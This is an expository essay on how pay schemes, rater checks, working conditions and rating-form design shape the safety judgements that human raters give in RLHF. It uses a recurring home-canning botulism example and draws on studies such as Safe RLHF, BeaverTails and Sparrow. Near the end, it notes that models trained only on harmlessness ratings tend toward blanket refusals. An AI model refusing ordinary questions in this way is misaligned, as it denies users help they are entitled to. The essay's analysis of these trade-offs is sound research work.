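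Zuo reaches a more optimistic result for jobs in which every task can be measured without bias, even if the measurements are noisy. If the worker's cost of effort follows a simple power rule, the best pay rate for each task is the same fixed fraction of its value to the employer. For example, the fraction is one half when doubling all efforts quadruples the cost. A developer who values a little more safety scrutiny three times as much as a little more attention to tone should then pay three times as much for it. Zuo assumes workers care only about their average pay, so noisy measurements don't matter to them, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for workers who dislike risk. But the biggest difference for a rating scheme is whether the developer has any unbiased measure of safety scrutiny.

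### Measuring a rater's care with one number

Some researchers have adapted these ideas to preference feedback. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model each rater as having a single quality level, η, between 0 and 1. The rater judges a share η of items carefully, and on those her choice follows the preferences of the wider population. On the rest she chooses at random, with even odds. The developer can't see η and has to estimate it.

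One way is to have an expert judge some of the same items and count how often the two agree. The chance of agreement is:

(1 + c̄η)/2

Here c̄ measures how clear-cut the items are and how far the rater and the expert share the same preferences. Many comparisons are close calls, which makes c̄ small. If c̄ were 0.2, a rater who was careful on 80% of items would agree with the expert 58% of the time, and a perfectly careful one would agree 60% of the time. Telling those two raters apart takes a great many items. On three of the four real datasets that the researchers examined, even an idealised expert check needed between 100 and 500 items per rater. A developer with that much expert time available could have the experts do the rating instead.

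The researchers' alternative is to show a rater some of the same items twice and see whether she gives the same answer. The chance that she does is:

(1 + (1 − δ)η)/2

δ allows for careful raters who sometimes change their minds. If it is 0.02, the same two people would repeat their answers 89% and 99% of the time, a much easier difference to detect. Self-consistency checks also need no expert, and they don't penalise a rater for having unusual tastes.

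Liu, Wang and colleagues then ask how a developer should pay on the basis of such checks. They use a principal-agent model, in which an employer (the principal) sets the pay of a worker (the agent) whose effort it can't observe. The simplest contract is a base wage plus a bonus for passing a test on n checked items. The researchers compare the developer's payoff with an ideal case in which it could see η directly. For large n, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to:

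1/√(n log n)

The paper gives this shortfall as Θ(1/√(n log n)) for n checked items, where Θ means "at this rate, up to a constant factor". Going from 25 checked items to 100 makes the shortfall only about 2.4 times smaller.

The shortfall shrinks slowly as the developer checks more items because the rater responds to the test. If her effort were fixed, checking more items would quickly make the result almost certain. But she chooses her effort after seeing the contract, and a more precise test lets her aim closer to the pass mark. Some risk of failing by bad luck always remains, and a rater who dislikes risk wants extra pay to accept it. If raters didn't mind risk, a well-chosen contract could remove the shortfall completely, however few items the developer checked.

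The slow rate applies only to contracts with two levels of pay. If pay rises steadily with the share of checks the rater passes, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so going from 25 items to 100 cuts it to a quarter. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no contract can improve on this rate. The practical advice is to pay raters a little for each check they pass, instead of a large bonus for reaching a threshold.

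### What a single quality score leaves out

In this model, η is the same for every item, and a careful judgement is careful in every respect. Real raters check some properties more carefully than others. A rater who compares tone with great care but never thinks about safety isn't choosing at random. Shown the two canning responses twice, she picks the friendly, dangerous one both times and gets a perfect score for self-consistency.

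Checking raters against an expert would work only slightly better. Suppose a rater disagrees with the expert only on the 2% of pairs in which a hazard should decide the outcome. An audit of 50 randomly chosen pairs has a 36% chance of containing no such pair. If it contains one, her agreement rate is 98%, which most organisers would consider very good.

Paying by such a score could make matters worse. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, consistency in general preferences is a measured task, while safety scrutiny goes unmeasured. The more accurately the developer measures consistency and the more it pays for it, the less reason a rater has to spend time on safety. A better approach would be to estimate a separate η for each property that matters, with its own checks. This would need more checked items, including some that the organisers know contain a safety problem.

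This is fine for the model's original purpose. Liu, Wang and colleagues wanted to measure care without assuming a true answer, because two people can reasonably prefer different styles. But the question of whether boiling kills botulism spores does have a true answer.

### Choosing known-answer items

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study golden questions, which are items with known answers. They conclude that the answers must be nearly certain, because a wrong answer to a close call reveals little about effort. The items must also look like ordinary ones, so that raters treat them the same way. The researchers recommend using a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred, and note that a small set is easier for raters to game.

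To find suitable items cheaply, they run an existing reward model over the unrated pairs and keep those on which it is most confident. They tested this on six preference datasets. In most of them, among the 10% of pairs on which the model was most confident, the response it scored higher matched the human choice more than 90% of the time.

They also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific. Some of the known-answer items were ordinary-looking pairs selected this way. Others contained an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option", a common attention check in surveys. The researchers then compared accuracy on the remaining items between people who got all the known-answer items right and people who got at least one wrong. The difference was larger when the known-answer items looked ordinary. This is good evidence that disguised items are better at identifying careful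 raters, but weaker evidence that they make anyone more careful, because the comparison groups people by how they performed on those items.

The selection method has a serious drawback for safety. A reward model trained on the choices of raters who overlooked a hazard may score the wrong response much higher than the right one. If it does this with the friendly canning advice, that pair could become a known-answer item with the wrong answer, and the scheme would penalize any rater who noticed the hazard. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having experts filter the candidates, which would catch some of these cases. For safety, it seems better to start with the experts, who could take a sound response, insert a realistic hazard and record the mistake.

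The two requirements also conflict with the payment arithmetic. Items that resemble the rest of the data would contain a hazard about 2% of the time, but the example needed more than 7.5% for the check to pay. A developer therefore has to include more hazards than occur naturally in the data. Raters may notice this and become more suspicious in general, which would be welcome up to a point but could also make them reject harmless answers.

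Organisers can't use these tools at all when the raters are ordinary users. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider people who see two responses to their own question and click on the better one. The company doesn't choose the questions, so it can't plant known-answer items, and it can't ask people to answer twice. Cai and Li suggest taking the two responses from two different models, one stronger than the other. If careful users prefer the stronger model's response with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability:

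½ + η(μ − ½)

With μ at 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, while an inattentive user picks it 50% of the time. The company can estimate each user's attentiveness from their past choices and train only on feedback from attentive users.

This is a clever way to detect random clicking, but it has the same weakness as other single scores. A user who keeps rejecting the stronger model's answers because they contain polished errors will look inattentive, and the filter may remove her. Users do have a stake in the answers that hired raters lack. Someone about to can her own beans has a strong reason to find out whether the advice is safe, although she gains nothing by rating it correctly afterwards.

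### Paying for agreement

When there is no expert and no known answer, organisers can compare raters with each other. Paying raters for agreement rewards careful ones, who should usually reach the same verdict, but it also rewards raters who miss the same thing.

Suppose 80% of raters overlook the boiling step and choose the friendly response, and the organisers pay $0.10 whenever a rater's choice matches that of another rater picked at random. Choosing the friendly response earns $0.08 on average, and choosing the safe one earns $0.02. A rater who spends a minute finding the hazard uses $0.30 worth of her time, and she loses another $0.06 on average if she then chooses the safe response. She is therefore better off financially if she chooses the friendly response despite the hazard and doesn't look for hazards next time.

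Paying raters for agreeing with each other favours the safe response only when more than half of the other raters would also choose it. It therefore rewards raters for catching obvious faults but penalises them for catching subtle ones that most others miss. The crowdworkers' majority verdicts in the tone experiment showed that most raters can miss the same fault. Paying for agreement with an expert has the same weakness if the expert is also skimming.

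### Time limits and rules against skipping

Some reported working conditions would make careful checking difficult. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that GlobalLogic had told its contractors, who rate answers from Google's Gemini, to stop skipping prompts that required specialised knowledge. They were to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked expertise. Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings help measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its algorithms.

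In September 2025, the Guardian reported that one GlobalLogic rater's time limit per task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. The rater had to read, fact-check and score responses of around 500 words in that time. Google again described the ratings as one of many aggregated data points that don't directly affect its models.

If the ratings serve only to evaluate models, as Google replied, a hazard that raters overlook doesn't enter the training data as a preference, although it could still make a model look safer than it is. Both reports rely on workers' accounts and internal documents about one contractor, and neither measured how many errors raters missed.

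A shorter time limit would cut into checking first, because a rater can leave out checking and still submit an answer. If reading and scoring a pair takes 12 minutes, a 30-minute limit leaves 18 minutes for looking things up and a 15-minute limit leaves three, so halving the limit removes five-sixths of the checking time. A rule against skipping would make raters score pairs they can't verify, and anyone using those ratings later would see the rater's doubt only if the rater's note stayed attached.

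There is little evidence about the people who compare responses for training. For *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (September 2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk reviewed public reporting on data work and found recurring accounts of low pay, insecure contracts, high volumes and little support. Most of that reporting concerns content moderators and people who label harmful material. Much less of it covers preference rating, and public sources rarely reveal whether the same workers do both jobs.

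### Could distress change what raters prefer?

Drawing on these accounts, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters who work for long periods under stress, or with distressing material, may come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They have no data for this hypothesis yet. A model trained on these raters' choices might be too quick to affirm what a distressed user says and too slow to suggest other help. If the raters' judgement has changed, paying them to check more wouldn't correct it, because they could already be reading every word.

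If some judgements come from raters in this state, and the state makes them more likely to prefer the comforting response, the overall preference shifts by the share of those judgements multiplied by the increase in likelihood. For example, if the share is 20% and the increase is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift.

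Shared working conditions would also make the data less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between judgements within a group. Those raters would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters, so the figure only illustrates what is possible.

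Under the hypothesis, a rater's preference for validation should grow as the rater sees more distressing content. Testing this requires records of what each rater saw and when, which companies don't publish. A proposed pilot study would instead compare three training stages of an open model, Tulu 3, on 200 prompts, a quarter of them neutral requests for information and the rest about distress, loneliness or borderline safety cases. It would test whether the proposed measures of validating language are reliable, but it couldn't show that raters' distress had any effect. Stronger evidence would require companies' records or experiments that vary raters' working conditions. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' preferences stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for changes in topic, model version and instructions.

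## Asking for one overall preference or a separate safety judgement

Longer time limits and better pay help only if raters know they should look for hazards. A developer can ask for an overall judgement, a single choice that covers every quality of a response, and explain in the instructions how much safety should count. Or the developer can ask about safety separately, which removes one of the four reasons a hazard can go unrecorded, because every rater is then asked about safety. It is harder to establish whether raters also notice more hazards.

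### Safety within one overall choice

An overall judgement can involve complicated rules. For InstructGPT's final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness, with one exception. Raters could choose the more helpful response if it was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and didn't concern a high-stakes matter such as medical advice, therapy or a loan application. If two responses were similarly helpful but had different faults, raters had to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, or mark a tie if they couldn't tell which that was. In borderline cases, they considered which response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

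Under these rules, any rater who knows about botulism should choose the stiff Response B in the green beans example, because bad real-world advice counts as harmful and a risk of fatal poisoning is more than a slight fault. But a rater who skims past the boiling step can follow the same rules and choose the friendly Response A. Clearer wording probably wouldn't help her, since all 19 raters who answered a survey agreed that the instructions were clear.

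Ouyang and colleagues left this order of priorities out of training because a model that learns to put safety first may generalise too far and refuse innocent requests, and because different applications carry different risks.

The reward model never used raters' answers to the yes-or-no questions about harm, but answering them could still have affected the data. Raters answered these questions before ranking the responses, so being asked about harmful advice might have made someone look again at the boiling step. Similarly, in a separate evaluation of toxic text, raters scored each output for toxicity and for how plausibly it continued the text before ranking the outputs. If all the outputs were plausible, toxicity mattered more than small differences in plausibility.

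### Separate tasks for helpfulness and harm

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers asked workers about helpfulness and harm in separate conversations. In those meant to provoke bad behaviour, workers chose the more harmful response, which made the conversation worse. The researchers believe this made it hard to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They recommend that workers mostly choose the better response in both kinds of conversation, because otherwise the data probably contains few examples of a model handling a hostile conversation well.

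*Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that the model trained on both datasets was still significantly more harmless than the one trained only on helpfulness data.

Workers judged one thing at a time, which should make it easier to concentrate. But a dangerous answer can appear in either kind of conversation. Someone who asks how to preserve green beans isn't trying to provoke a harmful answer, so the question belongs in the helpfulness task, where workers didn't have to say whether an answer was harmful. They did also have to consider honesty, which gave them some reason to check facts.

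In 2026, Anthropic still lists safety evaluation separately from preference selection, but the people comparing ordinary answers may also be expected to consider safety, depending on their instructions.

### Asking about one rule at a time

A safety question can be much narrower than "which response is more harmful?" *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes 23 short rules for Sparrow, an experimental DeepMind chatbot, including one against threats and another against financial advice. In a task called adversarial probing, a participant saw a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it in conversation, and then judged whether it had, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". In a separate task, raters chose the best of several responses.

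The researchers tested whether naming a rule made a difference. They collected 1,078 conversations with an early version of the chatbot. In about half, participants tried to make it break one specific rule. In the rest, they tried to make it say anything that could be considered harmful, with the specific rules listed as examples. Other raters then judged all the conversations against all the rules.

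Participants who were shown a single rule were more likely to get the chatbot to break it. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which people in the general group seldom seemed to think of, even though it was on their list. This is good evidence that a narrow question directs attention and that mentioning a hazard in a list may not be enough. But these participants were trying to cause violations, and naming a rule may help less when someone is reading a finished response.

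Raters also agreed more about whether the chatbot had broken any of the specific rules (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53) than about whether it had said something harmful in general (0.37). This could be because the question about rules was easier, not because raters were more careful. It is usually clear whether a chatbot gave financial advice, while people can reasonably disagree about what is harmful. Agreement remained low for some of the subtler rules, such as the one against microaggressions.

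A list of specific rules can also miss harms. In at least 19 of 566 conversations in the general group, participants found harms that none of the rules covered, all involving dangerous information or misinformation. A developer who asks about specific rules should therefore probably keep a general question as well.

When Glaese and colleagues trained the chatbot only on overall preferences, raters liked its responses more but it broke more rules. Adding rule judgements to the training reduced the violations. A few rules, including those on medical advice and stereotypes, remained a problem. The researchers suggest several causes, such as less data on those rules and the chatbot finding convincing web pages to support bad answers. They also note that many raters who compared responses had never worked on the rules and "may unknowingly pick rule-breaking responses". They didn't test this explanation,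 but it would make sense if raters mostly look for what the form asks about.

### Two judgements of the same pair

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, collected separate judgements of safety and helpfulness for the same answers. Around 70 crowdworkers first checked each answer for 14 kinds of harm, such as privacy violations, self-harm and dangerous misinformation. An answer counted as safe only if it passed all 14 checks. The workers then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for safety and once for helpfulness. In the safety ranking, every safe answer had to be placed above every unsafe one.

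Raters ranked helpfulness without considering law or morality at all. The instructions read, "what is important is to get the job done!" A detailed plan for a crime therefore ranked above a vague one. Separating helpfulness from safety this sharply spares raters from deciding how much harm a useful answer can justify.

Asking separate questions also means that each kind of fault has to fall under one of them. The helpfulness ranking ignored correctness too, and if two answers were similarly helpful, the more persuasive one ranked higher. False statements counted against safety only if they concerned personal safety, law or morality. In the instructions' examples, an answer saying that it is safe to eat 4,000 mg of salt counts as unsafe, while a completely wrong account of what happened on 6 January 2021 counts as safe.

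A rater who recognised the danger in the canning advice would label it unsafe under these rules. But a confident history answer full of mistakes could be labelled safe and also rank first for helpfulness. With a single overall question, a rater who spots those mistakes can at least rank the answer lower because of them.

A later dataset from the same university, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), closes much of this gap. Its helpfulness ranking puts accuracy first. Under its guidelines, raters should also look up many factual claims and withdraw questions that need expert knowledge they don't have, so a rater who can't verify a claim has a better option than guessing. But withdrawn questions leave the dataset, and some of them will be the ones where a false answer is most dangerous.

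### What higher agreement means

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison of the two approaches, using the BeaverTails method. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, but on 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Two people choosing at random would agree about half the time, so these differences are larger than they look. When the researchers checked a sample of the judgements themselves, they approved at least 90% of the separate ones but less than 80% of the overall ones.

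Agreement can rise like this even if nobody reads more carefully. Suppose one response is more helpful and the other is safer in 20% of pairs, and every rater notices everything. Half the raters put helpfulness first and half put safety first. On an overall question, two random raters will agree on only half of those pairs, so their total agreement is 90%. If the form asks about helpfulness and safety separately, their agreement rises to 100%. In this example, the separate questions usefully remove a disagreement about priorities but don't help anyone find a hazard.

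The two-stage form could also raise agreement between workers mechanically. In BeaverTails, workers ranked answers that already had safety labels, and a safe answer had to rank above an unsafe one. Two workers who see the same labels will therefore put many pairs in the same order, even if the labels are wrong.

BeaverTails is sometimes taken as further evidence for separate questions because agreement between the crowdworkers and the researchers rose from 60–70% to around 90% over two months. In the first two weeks, Ji and colleagues rejected every batch they inspected. They attribute much of the improvement to the two-stage form, which they say raised agreement by about 15%.

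But the first form had already asked about safety separately. Workers judged whether each answer was safe and then ranked the answers for both safety and helpfulness, all in a single pass. The new form split off the safety decision and broke it into 14 smaller questions. The improvement is therefore evidence for asking about safety in smaller steps, but it provides little evidence about whether to separate safety from helpfulness.

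Other things changed over those two months. The crowdworkers' employer requested several urgent face-to-face meetings with the researchers, and the two sides discussed workers' questions almost daily. The researchers accepted a batch only if they agreed with 90% of a sample. Workers therefore had good reason to learn how the researchers thought about contested subjects such as marijuana or gun control. That is valuable if the researchers are right, but workers could also have learned to repeat the researchers' mistakes.

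Agreement among the crowdworkers was lower. In the full dataset, they agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 62% of the time on which of two answers was more helpful and 61% of the time on which was safer. Crowdworkers seem to judge whether one answer is safe more consistently than which of two is safer, perhaps because the answers in many pairs are about equally safe.

None of these figures measures how many hazards raters found. Even a question only about harm can get unreliable answers, as the inconsistent scores in PluriHarms showed. A better test would plant known hazards in otherwise good responses, randomly assign raters to answer either an overall question or separate ones, and count how many hazards each group caught. It should also include harmless responses, because repeated questions about danger could lead raters to see hazards that aren't there.

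### Turning two judgements into one reward

A model can't give two responses at once, so the developer still has to decide how to combine helpfulness and safety. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) was trained with a separate reward model for each. Dai and colleagues object that with this kind of system, someone must adjust the balance by hand. Their alternative maximises helpfulness within a safety limit.

They trained a reward model, R, on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model, C, on the safety rankings together with the labels of "safe" and "unsafe". Both use the Bradley–Terry formula, which leaves the zero point arbitrary, but the labels give the cost model a meaningful one:

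P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−C))

A cost of zero means that a response is on the boundary. At a cost of 2, the chance that it is unsafe is 88%, and at −1 it is 27%. Training then aims for the highest average reward that keeps the average cost within a limit:

maximise average R, subject to average C ≤ −d

Here d sets how strict the limit is. Dai and colleagues used 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the next two. To enforce the limit, they trained the language model on a combined score:

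(R − λC) / (1 + λ)

λ is the weight on safety, and it changes during training. While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises, so unsafe responses lose more points. When the average cost is below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

Suppose the friendly canning advice has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and the stiff but correct response has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Before dividing by 1 + λ, the friendly response scores 2 and the correct one 1.5 if λ is 0.5. If λ rises to 1, the friendly response scores 1 and the correct one 2. The scores are equal when λ is two-thirds.

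This is weaker than a veto because the limit applies to the average cost. If 90 responses have a cost of −1 and ten have a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero even though ten responses are almost certainly unsafe. Dai and colleagues started from a rule that no response may have a positive cost, but replaced it with a limit on the average because they couldn't guarantee the rule for every response. A stricter limit makes such cases rarer but doesn't rule them out.

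The method also depends on raters noticing the hazard. If they labelled the friendly canning advice as safe, the cost model will learn to give similar responses a negative cost, and raising λ will make the problem worse by rewarding them for their supposed safety.

The method worked well on the hazards that raters recognised. Crowdworkers judged 53% of responses to a set of test prompts harmful before training and 2.5% harmful after three rounds. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights in place of the changing one. Very high or low weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and moderate ones still did worse than the changing weight. These results come from a small model from 2023, and GPT-4 judged the comparison of weights.

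It is harder to tell how much of the benefit came from asking two questions. PKU-SafeRLHF offers the fairest comparison available because its raters judged the same pairs both ways. The table shows how often the trained model beat its untrained version.

| Original model | Helpfulness, one judgement | Helpfulness, two judgements | Safety, one judgement | Safety, two judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
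| Alpaca, from Llama 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca, from Llama 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca, from Llama 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate judgements did better than single ones in every case, although the difference in safety was negligible for the first model. But the researchers used ordinary RLHF with the single judgements and the method with a safety limit with the separate ones, so either the type of judgement or the training method could have caused the improvement. The raters also saw labels and analyses suggested by GPT-4, so the results are less informative about what people notice on their own.

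### Objections to separate judgements

Separate questions take more work to answer. A BeaverTails worker had to consider 14 kinds of harm for each answer and then rank the answers twice. If the pay per pair stays the same, a longer form either lowers a rater's hourly wage or leaves less time for each question. A hurried rater may then answer the safety question from her general impression of the response. This halo effect would look like a separate safety judgement in the data.

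Developers can ask the safety question on only some pairs, or give it to a separate group of raters who are paid by the hour. Detailed answers may also be more useful per item than general ones. Glaese and colleagues trained one classifier to recognise violations of each rule, and another to recognise only whether a conversation broke any rule. They measured the chance that a classifier would score a random rule-breaking conversation above a random acceptable one. The rule-by-rule classifier reached 0.81 with half of the data, while the general one reached 0.77 with all of it. The two classifiers were also built differently, so the type of label may not explain the whole difference.

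A second objection is that separate judgements lose the context in which a risk might be acceptable. A rater who sees the whole request can decide that a blunt answer about drug interactions is worth the risk for a nurse but not for a distressed teenager. InstructGPT's evaluation rules relied on this kind of judgement when they let raters accept a slight fault in a much more helpful answer. Two separate rankings don't record how the rater would weigh helpfulness against safety, and λ then applies the same weight to every request.

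But raters don't all make this trade-off the same way, and an overall choice doesn't show how they made it. With separate judgements, a developer can use a stricter limit for a medical service than for a fiction-writing tool without collecting the data again. Ouyang and colleagues wanted this kind of flexibility, since what a model should refuse depends on where people use it. Developers can also ask for an overall preference after the separate judgements, as in PKU-SafeRLHF. This costs more, but it records both the rater's view of the trade-off and the reasons behind it.

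The most important practical objection is that if raters judge only harmlessness, a model can do well by refusing to answer anything. Ji and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained a model on Anthropic's public data for comparison with BeaverTails. The model often refused to answer or left out details, although they attributed this to the long conversations in that data, many of which had little to do with helpfulness or harmlessness.

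Instructions can make refusals less attractive. BeaverTails counts a flat refusal as safe, but an answer with useful guidance, facts or legal information as safer. Some of Sparrow's rules include exceptions. For example, the chatbot may not give financial advice but may answer general questions about investment. Dai and colleagues' training method also helps, because it puts less weight on safety once the average cost is within the limit, and a refusal that ignores the question should get a low helpfulness score.

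These measures work less well when the rater can't verify the answer. Suppose she is comparing the correct canning advice with a reply that declines to discuss home canning. Under the BeaverTails instructions, the correct advice should rank higher for safety because it tells people how to avoid botulism. But if she doesn't know whether a pressure canner prevents botulism, the refusal is the only reply she can be sure won't cause it.

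## How detailed the rating rubric should be

A developer who adds a safety question to the rating form also has to decide how many other questions to include. A rubric is a written list of criteria, each of which raters score separately for a response. It can have two items or forty. Each extra item gives the developer more information about the response but takes more of the rater's time.

Raters who know they should look for hazards will probably find more of them than raters who only give an overall judgement, so a more detailed rubric doesn't in itself leave safety under-examined. But a long list seems to add little over a short one, and it can do harm. Raters have less time for each item, their general impression can colour every score, they may neglect whatever isn't listed, and a single safety item counts for little in a large total. Most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields.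 No published experiment appears to have varied a rubric's detail and counted the dangerous AI responses raters caught.

Rubrics can be detailed in different ways. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, uses "holistic" for a single overall judgement, "analytic" for separate scores on broad qualities such as clarity, and "atomic" for a series of yes-or-no questions. A form with twenty yes-or-no questions may be less work than one with seven broad scores.

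### Telling raters what to look for

The closest study to the missing experiment comes from software development. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The researchers had planted two security flaws. The code wrote a user's password and email address to a log file whenever a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. Each participant received one of four sets of instructions.

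| Instructions | Found the logged passwords | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Look for security problems, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Look for security problems, with a 7-item checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

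Just mentioning security made a very large difference. The checklists added almost nothing, even though both had items that pointed to the planted flaws and the software warned participants about unanswered items. The shorter checklist contained only items relevant to the code, so irrelevant items can't explain why it added so little.

Participants who had no security instructions and missed the logged passwords most often said they had been concentrating on something else. Those who had the instructions and still missed MD5 most often cited a lack of knowledge. An instruction helps a reviewer who wasn't thinking about security, but a checklist item about weak encryption doesn't help much if the reviewer doesn't know that MD5 is weak. Similarly, "Is the heating method safe?" doesn't help a rater who has never heard of botulism.

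The experiment was too small to show that checklists are useless. With about 40 people per group, it could easily have missed an improvement of 10 or 15 percentage points. Everyone with a checklist also had the general instruction, so the results don't show what a checklist would do on its own. These reviewers had only security to think about, while someone comparing AI responses usually has to judge tone, accuracy and completeness as well.

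The evidence from AI responses themselves is weaker. In the study of confident errors, Hosking and colleagues collected overall quality scores from people who had checked for a list of errors and from others who hadn't seen the list. The first group's scores tracked the errors more closely. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the list primed them to weigh those errors more heavily. But the same people had marked the errors, so they already knew about any they had reported. Someone with a low opinion of a response may also have marked more errors in it. Priming is probably part of the explanation, and the result at least suggests that a list can influence the final choice as well as the individual scores.

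### Less time for each item

The median crowdworker in that study spent under three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error. That is less than 13 seconds for each of the 14 judgements, including reading time. With 20 criteria and the same pay, the time would fall to about 4.5 seconds per judgement, which is too short to look up a canning time.

Research on medical examiners suggests that such pressure does lower quality, at least on some kinds of form. *Optimizing assessors' mental workload in rater-based assessment* (Paravattil and Wilby, 2019) reviewed six studies of people who grade clinical skills. In one, Tavares and colleagues had senior students watch recorded encounters with patients and score either two or seven broad aspects of performance. The students who scored two aspects identified more of the relevant behaviours, agreed more with each other, and distinguished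 good performances from bad ones better. When the researchers repeated the experiment with experienced examiners, agreement was again higher with two aspects. In interviews, the examiners said they coped with the load by prioritising and simplifying.

Another study in the review compared checklists of 20 and 40 yes-or-no items and found no difference in accuracy or agreement. Raters were about 86% accurate on average, so a small loss might not have shown up. Still, the contrast makes sense, because a rater can quickly answer whether a trainee washed her hands, but judging her communication takes attention throughout the encounter. Safety items can also be quick or demanding. "Does the response tell the user to use a pressure canner?" takes a few seconds to answer, while "Is this advice safe?" could take an hour. Fifteen extra quick questions may therefore take less attention than three extra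 hard ones.

Mental overload may not explain these results. Some of the studies measured it with an armband that buzzed at random, on the theory that an overloaded rater would take longer to switch it off. Scoring fewer aspects improved the ratings without changing the delay. Either the armband is a poor measure or something else is responsible, such as raters having a clearer idea of what they are looking for.

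Developers can keep a detailed rubric without giving all of it to one person. In a later experiment, Tavares and colleagues compared examiners who each scored six aspects with teams of three who scored two each. The teams gave more feedback, on a wider range of points, and produced more reliable scores, but they needed three times as many viewings. The gains in feedback and reliability support giving the safety items to separate raters.

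### When one impression colours every score

A longer form can look more thorough than it is because of the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) notes that later researchers also use the term when one attribute influences the score for an unrelated attribute.

Suppose a rater has to score the friendly canning advice on 20 items. She likes the response, so she ticks all 20, including "safe to follow". The data now appears to contain a safety judgement, but she judged only how pleasant the response was. If the form had only one overall question, the developer would at least know that nobody had specifically vouched for the response's safety.

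Scores for different qualities should rise and fall together to some extent, because a good writer tends to be both clear and accurate. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) compares scores for the coherence and consistency of the same texts. Human scores had a correlation of 0.315, so one score accounted for about 10% of the variation in the other. When GPT-4 gave several scores at once, the correlation was 0.979, so one score accounted for about 96% of the variation and the second added almost no information. These figures are encouraging about human raters, but they come from a single comparison of two qualities, neither of which is safety.

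The usual remedy is to ask about each criterion separately. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, have their AI graders score one criterion per request, partly for this reason. Their main conclusions about cost and accuracy also held when the same graders scored whole rubrics at once, which is indirect evidence that the problem is less severe in current models. Asking separately is less practical for human raters, who would have to reread the response for each criterion or rely on their memory of it.

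A simpler option is to require the rater to highlight the sentence that contains the riskiest advice before she scores safety. She can't do this from a general impression, and a developer can check whether she picked the boiling step.

### What the list leaves out

A list can also give raters a reason to ignore whatever isn't on it. Chen and colleagues describe this problem in AI graders, which tend to focus on the stated criteria and disregard other faults. They also report that adding criteria creates more chances for them to interfere with one another, and that rubrics can improve accuracy on ordinary examples while lowering it on adversarial ones. A fluent response with a single hidden hazard is more like the adversarial examples. Human raters may be better than AI graders at noticing faults that aren't listed, but they have little reason to look for them if they are paid to complete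 the form.

Two well-known datasets, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, have no score for harm. UltraFeedback, from 2023, used GPT-4 to score responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Accurate instructions for making a poison could score well on every item in either dataset's rubric.

The early work on fine-grained feedback had a similar gap, because its fault categories didn't include harm. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) had raters mark the exact stretches of a long answer that were irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, false or unverifiable, and note any missing information. The researchers then trained a separate reward model for each group of faults. Marking stretches of text records where a fault is, which adding criteria does not. If a rater marks the boiling step, the developer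 knows she saw it, and training can penalise that sentence without penalising the sound advice around it.

Developers can also write criteria for each request, so that an item can name a specific hazard. For *RubricBench* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had annotators write two to ten yes-or-no items per request, most often four to six. The items include things a user would expect without asking, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. Similarly, a food safety expert could write the item about the pressure canner, and a rater who knows nothing about botulism could then check it in seconds. AI graders' verdicts were about 27 percentage points better with the annotators' rubrics than with rubrics written by models, so the content of the items matters a great deal.

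The annotators wrote their items before seeing any responses. This prevented them from tailoring the list to a favourite response, but they had to guess what could go wrong. An expert who expects bad advice about boiling may not expect a response that recommends cracked jars. A general question, such as "Is there anything else here that could hurt someone?", can cover some of what the expert didn't foresee.

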